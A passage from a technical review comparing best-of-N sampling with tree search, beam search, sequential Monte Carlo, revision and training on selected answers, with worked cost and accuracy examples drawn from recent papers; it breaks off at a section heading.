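Speculative rejection, described in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), changes best-of-N less than the other methods do. Short prefixes take up little memory on a graphics processor (GPU), so the method begins many more answers than the GPU could hold at full length. Whenever memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores all the prefixes, and the method drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It returns the highest-scoring completed answer.

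Suppose a GPU has enough memory for 120 answers of 1,600 tokens each. A program could start 1,920 answers, which would fill the memory when each reached 100 tokens. If it then dropped half, the remaining 960 would fill the memory again at 200 tokens. After halving the number three more times, the program would have 120 answers left and could run them to full length. It would generate 576,000 tokens in total, less than a fifth of the 3.1 million that best-of-1,920 would generate.

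Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and a Mistral reward model, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 H100 GPUs to match the score that speculative rejection reached on one GPU. Each GPU could run best-of-120, so this corresponds to N between 1,920 and 3,840.

The reported 16- to 32-fold saving is therefore in GPU time, and the saving in tokens may be much smaller. Some of the GPU time saving may come from software, because the researchers built an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers left fewer opportunities to reject any.

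A higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better answer, so Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with those of best-of-120. With a different reward model, speculative rejection won 66% of these comparisons on average across three generators, while best-of-3,840 won 63%. For Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 won 76% and speculative rejection won 69%.

The main risk is discarding the answer that would have scored highest. If early and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, rejecting the lower half of 64 prefixes discards that answer about 0.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 10% of the time. The method may suit chat because the opening of an answer can reveal a lot about the rest. For example, when asked how to break into a bank account, a model may begin with a refusal or with instructions, which the reward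 model can distinguish immediately. The first line of a mathematical solution often reveals less.

### What a fair comparison has to count

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose that researchers report generation, scoring, other checks and waiting time separately. They approximate the amount of computation as

cost ≈ 2 · P_g · T_g + 2 · P_r · T_r + cost of other checks

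Here P_g and P_r are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the reward model, and T_g and T_r are the numbers of tokens they process.

Suppose a generator with one billion parameters writes 32 answers of 500 tokens, and a reward model with seven billion parameters scores them. Generation takes about 32 trillion operations, and scoring the finished answers takes 224 trillion. If the reward model instead scores each partial answer from the beginning after every 50 tokens, scoring takes 1,232 trillion. The total is then almost five times as high for the same number of generated tokens. Storing the reward model's intermediate results can avoid most of the increase, but this takes memory.

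The methods can also differ in waiting time. Unlike best-of-N, beam search and sequential Monte Carlo have to pause for scoring after each step, and each trial in Monte Carlo tree search depends on the results of earlier ones. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) proposes a way to run these trials in parallel and notes that tree search takes more computation time than beam search or best-of-N.

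Wei and colleagues report that on tasks with reliable checks, tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% over a single answer generated by picking the most probable token at each step. Best-of-N also improves on that baseline, so these gains don't show how much better tree search is than best-of-N.

### Where search has done better

The best-known result in favour of search is on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treated each equation as a step. It prompted GPT-4 to propose possible equations and then to judge three times whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It kept the five best partial solutions, so the method was a beam search in which GPT-4 both proposed and evaluated the equations.

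| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 solutions | 9% |
| Oracle selection from 100 solutions | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one prefix | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five prefixes | 74% |

The search beat even oracle selection, so it found solutions that 100 independent attempts missed. It generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,700 for the 100 attempts, but needed more calls to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the number as about four calls for each of roughly 70 prefixes.

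The puzzle suits tree search unusually well. About 60% of the sampled solutions had failed after the first equation, so early checks could save a lot of work. A judge also needs only the remaining numbers to evaluate a partial answer. Some of the gain may also come from variety, because the program prompted for several different equations at once.

Results on competition mathematics are more mixed. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared best-of-N with beam search using a PaLM 2 model from Google and budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. Their beam search sampled four continuations of each prefix it kept. With a budget of 16, it kept four prefixes and extended each in four ways, so it always had 16 continuations in progress and generated roughly as much text as best-of-16.

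Beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard problems, where the generator seldom reached the right answer. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the process reward model. Neither method made much progress on the hardest problems. By picking the better method for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues could nearly match or exceed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate how hard each problem was.

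### Where best-of-N has held its own

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate the scores have to be. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short Python programs for school math problems. They compared best-of-5 with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, using simulated judges whose accuracy they controlled. A judge with 80% accuracy returned the true score s 80% of the time and the reversed score, 1 − s, otherwise.

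Best-of-5 improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when the judge's accuracy was 80% or less, then improved sharply and overtook it at about 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it kept generating trial completions.

This version of tree search needs such an accurate judge partly because it gives each new step the highest score among the completions that begin with it. Suppose a bad step has five completions, all wrong. If the judge reverses 20% of scores, at least one of the five gets a perfect score 67% of the time. With 10% reversed, this still happens 41% of the time. The search runs this risk at every step, whereas best-of-5 makes only one choice. Averaging the scores would be less sensitive to a single error, so the 90% threshold does not necessarily apply to every tree search.

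Real judges were mostly less than 90% accurate. Given one correct program and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database questions and 94% of the time on the math problems. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% to 62% of the time. Showing the judges the results of running the programs helped, but tree search still did almost no better than best-of-5. These judges are now old, and a stronger one might reach 90% on more tasks.

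Even a perfect judge didn't always help tree search. Chen and colleagues looked at 25 database questions that tree search failed but that repeated correction of a complete answer solved. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong branch when several had the same score. A judge of complete programs may give every partial program a zero until some completion is correct, which leaves tree search with no basis for choosing among them.

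In a later comparison, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) combined a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with a trained process reward model from the same family. Each model had seven billion parameters. They tested the pair on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 million |
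| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Oracle selection from 8 answers | 79.8% | 82 million |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. But beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search 11 times as many, which strengthens the case for best-of-N. Greedy search, which is beam search with one prefix, used less compute than best-of-8 and was only about a point less accurate.

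The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one question set, MMLU-STEM, where tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, the averages are 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8. The results are therefore good evidence that this tree search gave too little benefit for the computation it used, but weak evidence that it gave worse answers.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but dropped it (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The plan was to train the generator and a value model on the answers that search found, then repeat the process, as AlphaGo and AlphaZero did with games. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives two reasons for the failure. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting the number at each prefix could trap the search among mediocre answers. It was also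 hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step.

The DeepSeek report gives no accuracy figures for the attempt, so it shows only that one capable team could not make the training loop work. It also acknowledges that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. The report is therefore weaker evidence against search at inference time than people often assume.

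### Why early scores are less useful

Cinquin and colleagues found that the process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the finished answer at about 0.5 near the end of an answer and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed with equal spread among correct and wrong answers, a correct answer outscores a wrong one about 79% of the time near the end and 71% of the time ten steps earlier. Beam search makes a permanent choice at each step using these weaker early scores, whereas best-of-N can choose between answers using the more reliable late scores.

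They attribute the decline to a reward model that doesn't assign credit correctly to individual steps. But some decline would occur even with perfect scores. If a generator has an even chance of success after every sensible first step, no score for that step can predict the result. Both explanations are reasons to score later, but better training can fix only the errors in the reward model.

Other results suggest that such errors contributed. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates per step than with six, although more candidates should help if the scores identify good steps. The reward model was also less reliable on problems unlike those in its training data. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the search methods, possibly because the version tested used only the scores of completed answers.

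The seven-point gap between best-of-8 and oracle selection shows that final scores were also far from perfect. Better scores could therefore help both methods, and more accurate early scores would particularly help search. For now, Wei and colleagues recommend simple reranking or a small vote when scores correlate weakly with correctness, problems are short or easy, or checking uses most of the budget.

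### Search that can undo a mistake

Small errors in early scores can add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a generator that writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each position. A string is valid if it contains no *c*, so a fair sample of valid strings would have equal numbers of *a* and *b* on average. If the process reward model overrates every prefix that ends in *a* by 10%, a sampler that uses these scores to choose one letter at a time picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes an average of 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is only about 50, so a fair sample would almost never contain that many.

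Their method, VGB, sometimes deletes the last step. At each move, the program compares two kinds of weight:

- for adding a step: the generator's probability of that step × the score of the extended prefix
- for deleting the last step: the score of the current prefix

The program then picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. If every score equals the prefix's true value, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for deleting one, so the program goes forward and back equally often.

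In the three-letter example, VGB deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time after an a and 48.8% of the time after a b. The inflated score makes VGB more likely to write an a, but also more likely to delete it. If the scores for complete answers are exact, these effects cancel, and the completed strings approach a fair sample of the valid ones.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works when every score for a partial answer is within a constant factor of the true value. The method needs many moves because half of them go backwards. For answers of H steps, the number of moves grows roughly as H², or as H³ in their basic version, which may have to restart several times before it ends on a complete answer. Ignoring constants, an answer of 100 steps could take 10,000 moves.

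When the scores are accurate only on average and the final check is also imperfect, VGB guarantees only that most good answers have a reasonable chance of appearing. The researchers suggest combining it with best-of-N by running VGB several times and selecting the best result.

So far, VGB has been tested on small tasks. On balanced brackets, it combined accuracy and variety better than several methods that choose among short blocks of text, with a similar number of calls to the generator. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking, but the two methods showed no clear difference in the types of data. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these benefits require extra computation. They have shown that search can work with imperfect scores, but not that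 VGB beats best-of-N on hard mathematics with the same amount of computation.

### What sequential Monte Carlo adds

Sequential Monte Carlo deals with bad scores by keeping many prefixes instead of going back. Golowich and colleagues prove that the distance between its output and a fair sample of correct answers is at most

H · √( A · (1 + D) / N )

The distance runs from 0 to 1. H is the number of steps, D measures the process reward model's error, and A is the largest factor by which a step needs to become more likely. If the generator gets each step right half the time and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, A is 2.

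This guarantee is of little use at ordinary sample sizes. With ten steps, A = 2 and D = 1, the limit is 20/√N. At N = 32 this is 3.5, which rules nothing out because the distance cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.2 would take 10,000 prefixes. Golowich and colleagues also prove that the standard method needs more prefixes for longer answers even if every score is perfect, because the random copying introduces errors. A variant that accepts or rejects each extended prefix separately avoids this.

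The practical results were much better than the guarantee. Golowich and colleagues compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-32 on MATH-500, using a Qwen2.5 generator with about one billion parameters and the same process reward model as Cinquin and colleagues. Both methods returned the answer with the highest final score. Across 100 runs per problem, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of problems. Results on the AIME mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025 were similar.

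Both methods had 32 answers in progress, so they generated roughly the same amount of text. But sequential Monte Carlo also scored unfinished answers, using a reward model about seven times as large as the generator. If that model reprocesses each prefix from the beginning, the extra computation would be enough to generate a much larger best-of-N sample. The comparison therefore shows that sequential Monte Carlo does better with the same number of answers, but not that it does better with the same amount of computation.

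The weak generator may explain why search helped here but not in the tests by Cinquin and colleagues. A small model makes more mistakes for a process reward model to catch, and Snell and colleagues found that search helps more when the generator rarely succeeds on its own. The search methods also differ, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The theory also failed to predict which scores would work best. When Golowich and colleagues made the differences between scores larger or smaller, the settings with larger measured error often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that exaggerating the differences removes wrong prefixes more effectively while also removing some kinds of correct answer, a loss that is acceptable when only one correct answer is needed.

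### Making larger budgets useful

A search can also waste its budget by revisiting the same few branches too often. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found this in an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They replaced its rule for choosing among the first branches with sequential halving, which gives all candidates the same number of trials, drops the weaker half and repeats with the rest.

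With eight candidates and 24 trials, for example, the program runs three rounds of eight trials. It tries all eight candidates once, the best four twice more, and the best two four times more. The final two therefore get seven trials each, and every candidate gets at least one, even if another scores well early by luck. The researchers also added random noise when choosing the initial candidates.

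| Search budget | GSM8K, standard search | GSM8K, new method | Game of 24, standard search | Game of 24, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The new method prevented the decline at large budgets, although on GSM8K it gained only half a point from the medium to the large budget. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

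Best-of-32 reached 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens per problem and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with about 2,500. Search with a small budget did better with at most 2,000 tokens. Beating best-of-32 with fewer tokens is stronger evidence for search than beating it with more would be, though the token counts leave out the compute used to score prefixes. With the large budget, search on GSM8K used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, about five times as many as best-of-32, for a gain of five points.

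The value network's training may explain why these results differ from the Cinquin results. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained it on the same generator's partial solutions to problems from the same two tasks, so its early scores were more likely to be accurate than those of a general process reward model on unfamiliar problems.

### Tests on reasoning models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. The two from 2026 used a generator with about one billion parameters and Llama2-7B, which dates from 2023. None compares best-of-N and tree search with equal computation on a leading model of 2026.

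Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested larger reasoning models on the AIME competitions and difficult science questions. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, beam search became much less accurate once the beam held more than two prefixes. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, a wider beam brought no improvement or made results worse.

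Their program ranked prefixes by the model's own probability and used no reward model. The results are therefore good evidence against searching for the most probable reasoning, but they provide little evidence about search guided by a process reward model. The researchers also compared beam search with forms of voting, not with best-of-N using a learned score.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that the best method depends on how varied a model's answers are. If the answers are fairly similar, exploring one line of reasoning more deeply can help even with weak feedback. If they vary widely, parallel samples already explore many possibilities, and deep search needs strong feedback at each step, such as scores from a trained process reward model. The paper finds this pattern in earlier studies, but those studies also differed in their models and tasks.

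Its own experiments show how token limits can distort a comparison. The researchers allowed some reasoning models 11,264 tokens because they wrote long solutions, but one Nemotron model still ran out. This lowered its score with ordinary sampling and made the other strategies look much better, so part of their apparent advantage came from the short limit.

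## How revision, training and tool use change the case for best-of-N

A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, and the working can contain several attempts at the problem. The model may start a proof, write "that was wrong" and begin again. The mistake stays in the prefix because generation only adds text to the end, but the final answer can be based on the second attempt. The earlier ten-step example assumed that one wrong step ruins the answer, which is often false for a reasoning model.

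### Search inside one long answer

In external tree search, a program scores prefixes and decides which to extend. A reasoning model can do something similar in the text it generates. It proposes a step, checks it, and writes something like "go back to the case where n is even". Xiang and colleagues argue that this makes exploration more efficient because the model can read its earlier attempts while it writes the next one, which it can't do in best-of-N.

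The weakness is that there is only one prefix. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can recover from an early misconception only by revising it. An external program can discard a bad prefix even when the generator detects no error in it.

Remembering failed attempts also saves fewer tries than one might expect. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches works. A model that picks an approach independently at random each time needs ten tries on average, while one that never repeats an approach needs 5.5. Any larger saving has to come from reusing partial results, such as a lemma from a failed proof. Xiang and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models repeat many equivalent steps, so they don't get the full benefit of remembering.

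Xiang and colleagues propose teaching a model this kind of search by running an external search, writing out its whole course as one text, including dead ends, and fine-tuning the model on the texts that end in a verified solution. Imitation alone may work poorly, however. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with methods that use a reward in training or search. In its analysis, a model can write up to H tokens, and its reward is the number of tokens left when it first reaches a correct solution. With n training examples, imitation can fall short by about H/√n, while a simple reward-based method falls short by at most about H/n, ignoring constants. If H and n are both 10,000, that is 100 tokens compared with one. The proof requires that the original model's correct solutions vary a lot in length and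 that the model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − p)·r − p·d

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p is below r/(r + d). If r is 20% and d is 5%, a model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 points and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5.

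They tested several methods on 60 competition problems. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| One attempt, then a critique and a revision | 80.0% | $0.096 |
| Vote between two attempts | 78.3% | $0.098 |
| Three attempts, from which the same model picks one | 86.7% | $0.176 |

Revision and the two-way vote use almost the same amount of compute, and their scores differ by one problem. The comparison is also unfair to parallel sampling, because a vote between two readable answers always returns the first. In one of the two problems that revision recovered, the first attempt had produced no answer. Choosing among three attempts did better but used nearly twice as much compute, and its gain over one attempt was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

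Other comparisons had different results. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for each difficult science question. Refining one answer beat a vote among independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. Because the comparison was with voting, the result is weak evidence about best-of-N with a good reward model. Setlur and colleagues compared best-of-N with s1, a model that had learned long reasoning by imitation, and found best-of-N more accurate across a range of budgets.

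*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method for making s1 and similar models reason for longer. The software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". Doing this two, four or six times kept improving the model's results to some extent.

Galanti and colleagues compared one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it on three sets of programming problems, using the visible tests to choose a program.

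| Benchmark | More accurate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | One reasoning attempt, by 1.3 points | Reasoning was 1.6 times faster |
| MBPP+ | One reasoning attempt, by 0.2 points | Eight attempts were 2.3 times faster |
| LiveCodeBench | Eight attempts, by 1.3 points | About equal |

Neither method is consistently better, and a developer can use both. A long reasoning text is a single sample, so best-of-N can select among several. With reasoning models, even a crude selector can work. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that returning the shortest of N solutions matched or beat voting. Long solutions may often be ones where the model's reasoning went wrong.

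Very long texts also require disproportionately more computation. With full attention, the standard mechanism by which a model relates each token to all earlier ones, computation grows with the square of the length, so one text of 100,000 tokens needs ten times as much attention computation as ten texts of 10,000. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that at an average of about 100,000 tokens, one training step took roughly four hours on 256 A100 processors. To use larger budgets, its researchers instead ran parallel threads, each of which checked and revised its own work.

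### Feeding good attempts back into the prompt

A program can also combine sampling with revision by showing the generator its best earlier answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, December 2025) proved that this can take fewer samples than best-of-N if the generator is a mixture of several strategies.

For example, suppose a generator uses a good strategy 5% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time.

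| Strategy | Excellent answers | Promising answers | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (used 5% of the time) | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Bad (used 95% of the time) | 0% | 1% | 99% |

An independent draw is excellent 0.5% of the time, so best-of-N needs 200 draws on average to find an excellent answer. Now suppose the program puts the first promising answer into the prompt. The proof assumes that the generator treats earlier answers as samples from one strategy and continues with that strategy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the good strategy rises to

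0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 68%

The next draw is then excellent 6.8% of the time. Finding the first answer that is at least promising takes 29 draws on average, and the whole search takes about 42.

The program has to filter the answers it feeds back into the prompt, because five poor ones would reduce the probability of the good strategy from 5% to 0.17% and make excellent answers about 30 times rarer. Reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, a method by Yu and colleagues, therefore adds an answer to the prompt only if its score exceeds a threshold. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring answer of all.

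In the proof, the limit on the number of draws depends on how often the generator as a whole writes the best answer if there is no feedback, and on how often the best single strategy writes it if there is. Feedback can't do better than the best single strategy because a prompt can only shift weight from one strategy to another. In the example, the limits are roughly 200 draws without feedback and 10 with it. The filtered method's guarantee lies between them, and it improves on best-of-N only when a problem is hard enough, because on an easy problem independent sampling finds the answer before the program has collected useful examples. The result doesn't contradict the limits that Huang and colleagues proved, since those apply to methods that always sample from the original prompt.

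The assumptions are strong. Any answer above the threshold must be clearly more likely under the best strategy than under the others, and the score must be the true reward. If the reward model overrates a bad strategy, the program feeds its answers back and the generator produces more of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Ordinary best-of-N doesn't have this risk because a bad answer never affects later draws.

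In experiments with two small Qwen3 models and up to 128 answers per problem, the filtered method consistently beat best-of-N. Its lead held or grew with the budget on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition, but best-of-N gradually caught up on three other benchmarks. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 did worse. With a weaker reward model that scored only complete answers, accuracy fell slightly at large budgets.

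Feeding back every answer, good or bad, did slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier MATH-500 problems but much better on the hardest. This fits the theory poorly, because the theory suggests that unfiltered feedback should do most harm on hard problems, where wrong answers are most common. The generator was probably correcting its earlier attempts as well as imitating them, and the mixture model leaves out correction. In the theorem-proving experiments described earlier, however, a model did worse when it saw its own failed proof, so the effect of showing failures depends on the model and the task.

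### Spending more compute than training did

How far one long attempt can replace many short ones also depends on how the model was trained. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, November 2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes scaling within the compute used per task in training from scaling beyond it. Suppose a model's reasoning in training never exceeded 100,000 tokens. If a million tokens give no better results than 100,000, the model scales only within its training range. If results keep improving beyond 100,000, the model shows what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

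Tillman sets the boundary at the compute per task below which 99% of all training compute was spent, so that a single enormous training task doesn't change the classification. Two numbers describe performance past the boundary. The ceiling is the multiple of the boundary at which performance stops rising, and the slope is the actual gain divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. For example, if the trend predicts a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% and accuracy reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5.

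The distinction matters for best-of-N because parallel sampling never requires an attempt longer than those in training. A developer with ten times the compute can still run ten attempts if the model has reached its ceiling, but one longer attempt may be a better use of that compute if it hasn't. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this because laboratories seldom reveal how much compute they use for each training task.

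### Training on selected answers

Best-of-N can also produce training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert uses the term, a developer fine-tunes the generator on the answers that best-of-N selects. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used this method to improve its chat models. For the next generation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and trained the next model on the answers a reward model ranked highest.

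Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, turned this into an explicit attempt to copy the best-of-N distribution. Let q be that distribution and π the model in training. Their method reduces two KL divergences at once:

- KL(q‖π), by fine-tuning on best-of-N winners. This pushes the model to cover everything that best-of-N would return, but can spread its probability too widely.
- KL(π‖q), by reinforcement learning. This steers the model away from answers that best-of-N would seldom return, but can leave it with too little variety.

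In the second part, the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile u, because best-of-N is the optimum for that reward, as shown earlier. Estimating u accurately would take many samples, but the practical version of BOND uses only two. An answer receives −log 16 if it scores below both samples and zero otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log ½, the correct value. At the 10th percentile, the average is −2.25 and the correct value is −2.30.

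BOND also reaches a large N without drawing a large sample. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-2, the best of two of its answers is equivalent to the best of four from the original model. The winner's percentile among the original model's answers is below t with probability t² after one round and (t²)² = t⁴ after two. Each round doubles N, so six rounds give best-of-64. The practical method draws three answers per prompt at each step and updates its starting model slightly after every step instead of in separate rounds.

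Once training is finished, the model writes one answer instead of N. In the earlier example with N = 64 and answers of 300 tokens, this would cut generation from 19,200 tokens to 300. The training is done once, however many people use the model, so it saves compute overall when there are many requests. Google used BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, it achieved a higher reward-model score at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths.

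Training also makes the reward model's mistakes harder to remove. If a reward model prefers long answers, a developer who uses best-of-N can replace the reward model or reduce N the same day. After training, the preference is in the generator's weights and remains even if the developer stops using the reward model. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually causes overoptimization, and repeated rounds of training increase the effective N exponentially. They conjecture that a reward based on percentiles is harder to exploit than the raw score.

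The effects of training and selection also multiply. If a model is trained to imitate best-of-16 perfectly, and a developer then picks the best of 64 of its answers with the same reward model, the result is equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 answers from the original model. A sample size that was safe before training may therefore be too large afterwards.

### How training changes the gain from further sampling

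When a program can check answers, developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is correct. This raises accuracy on a single attempt, but it can reduce coverage when many answers are sampled. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points and coverage at 4 to 16 attempts rose by about 4.8 points, but coverage at 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

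*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) attributes such reversals to strategies shared across many problems. Suppose 70% of problems are easy and 30% are hard. Strategy A solves easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones never. Strategy B solves easy problems 40% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. Training favours strategy A because it earns more reward on average.

| | Uses strategy A | One attempt | Coverage at N = 64 |
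|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 95% | 55% | 84% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the loss to problems the original model rarely solves. Training draws a small group of answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its original distribution on those problems. On a set of olympiad problems, this method improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage over the standard method.

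Reinforcement learning does not always cause this loss of coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs, and reinforcement learning raised coverage at every N tested. At N = 256, coverage was 96.3%, up from 85.7% before this training. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier model did not, and missed one that the earlier model solved. The earlier model had already been fine-tuned for the task, however, and the gap narrowed as N grew. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites conflicting studies, including one in which prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

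The coverage lost in training matters for best-of-N only if the selector can find rare correct answers. A proof checker can, so the original model may be the better generator when N is very large. With an ordinary reward model, gains often level off or reverse before N is large enough for the original model to overtake the trained one. A developer who plans to draw 4 or 16 answers is probably better off with the trained model.

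### When actions have consequences

Best-of-N can substitute for planning when actions only add text and discarded attempts have no lasting effects. Both conditions may fail when a model uses tools. The model runs a program, reads the result and decides what to do next, and some of its actions may be permanent.

Best-of-N still works well for repairing software in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. A program starts 64 identical copies and lets the model make a separate attempt in each. Within each attempt, the model can respond to error messages instead of following a fixed plan. The program then tests the results, keeps the best and deletes the rest. No attempt affects another, and the tests run on the same files that the user will receive.

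Best-of-N is riskier when attempts have real effects. If the task is to book a flight on a live website, 64 complete attempts could buy 64 tickets. Even if the model can cancel the extra tickets, the cancellations may cost money, and its earlier purchases may have raised the price or taken the last seat. The chance of an irreversible mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong person, also grows with N. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

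A developer can sample 64 plans, score them and carry out only one. But the reward model scores each plan before the website has responded, so the chosen plan may depend on a flight that has sold out. The model can also search and compare freely while it is only reading pages, since looking up a price usually changes nothing, and then apply the most careful selection just before the payment. This recovers part of the benefit of best-of-N.

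Yang and colleagues tested what happens when restarts are ruled out. They sampled complete answers for mathematics and programming, but for tasks in everyday apps and in a computer terminal, they sampled plans and executed one. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to a single attempt, in percentage points. Token use was capped for all methods but was not equal across them.

| Task | Can actions be undone? | Choose from two | Same model chooses from three answers or four plans | Revise |
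|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | Yes | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Apps | No | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Terminal | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The large loss in programming came mostly from counting a problem as failed when the judge model returned no usable choice, which happened often. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. Selecting programs with the example tests supplied with each problem gained 6.8 points and took less compute than using the judge.

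The losses on app tasks are weaker evidence than they look. With one of the five models, 159 of 160 tasks failed at a planning or selection stage, so those failures don't measure the quality of the plans. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78 of the 160 tasks in one attempt, 82 when it chose between two plans, and 55 when it stopped to review its work every two steps. A better model helped far more on these tasks than choosing between plans did, as Claude Opus 5.5 solved 148 in one attempt.

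### Agents that share what they find

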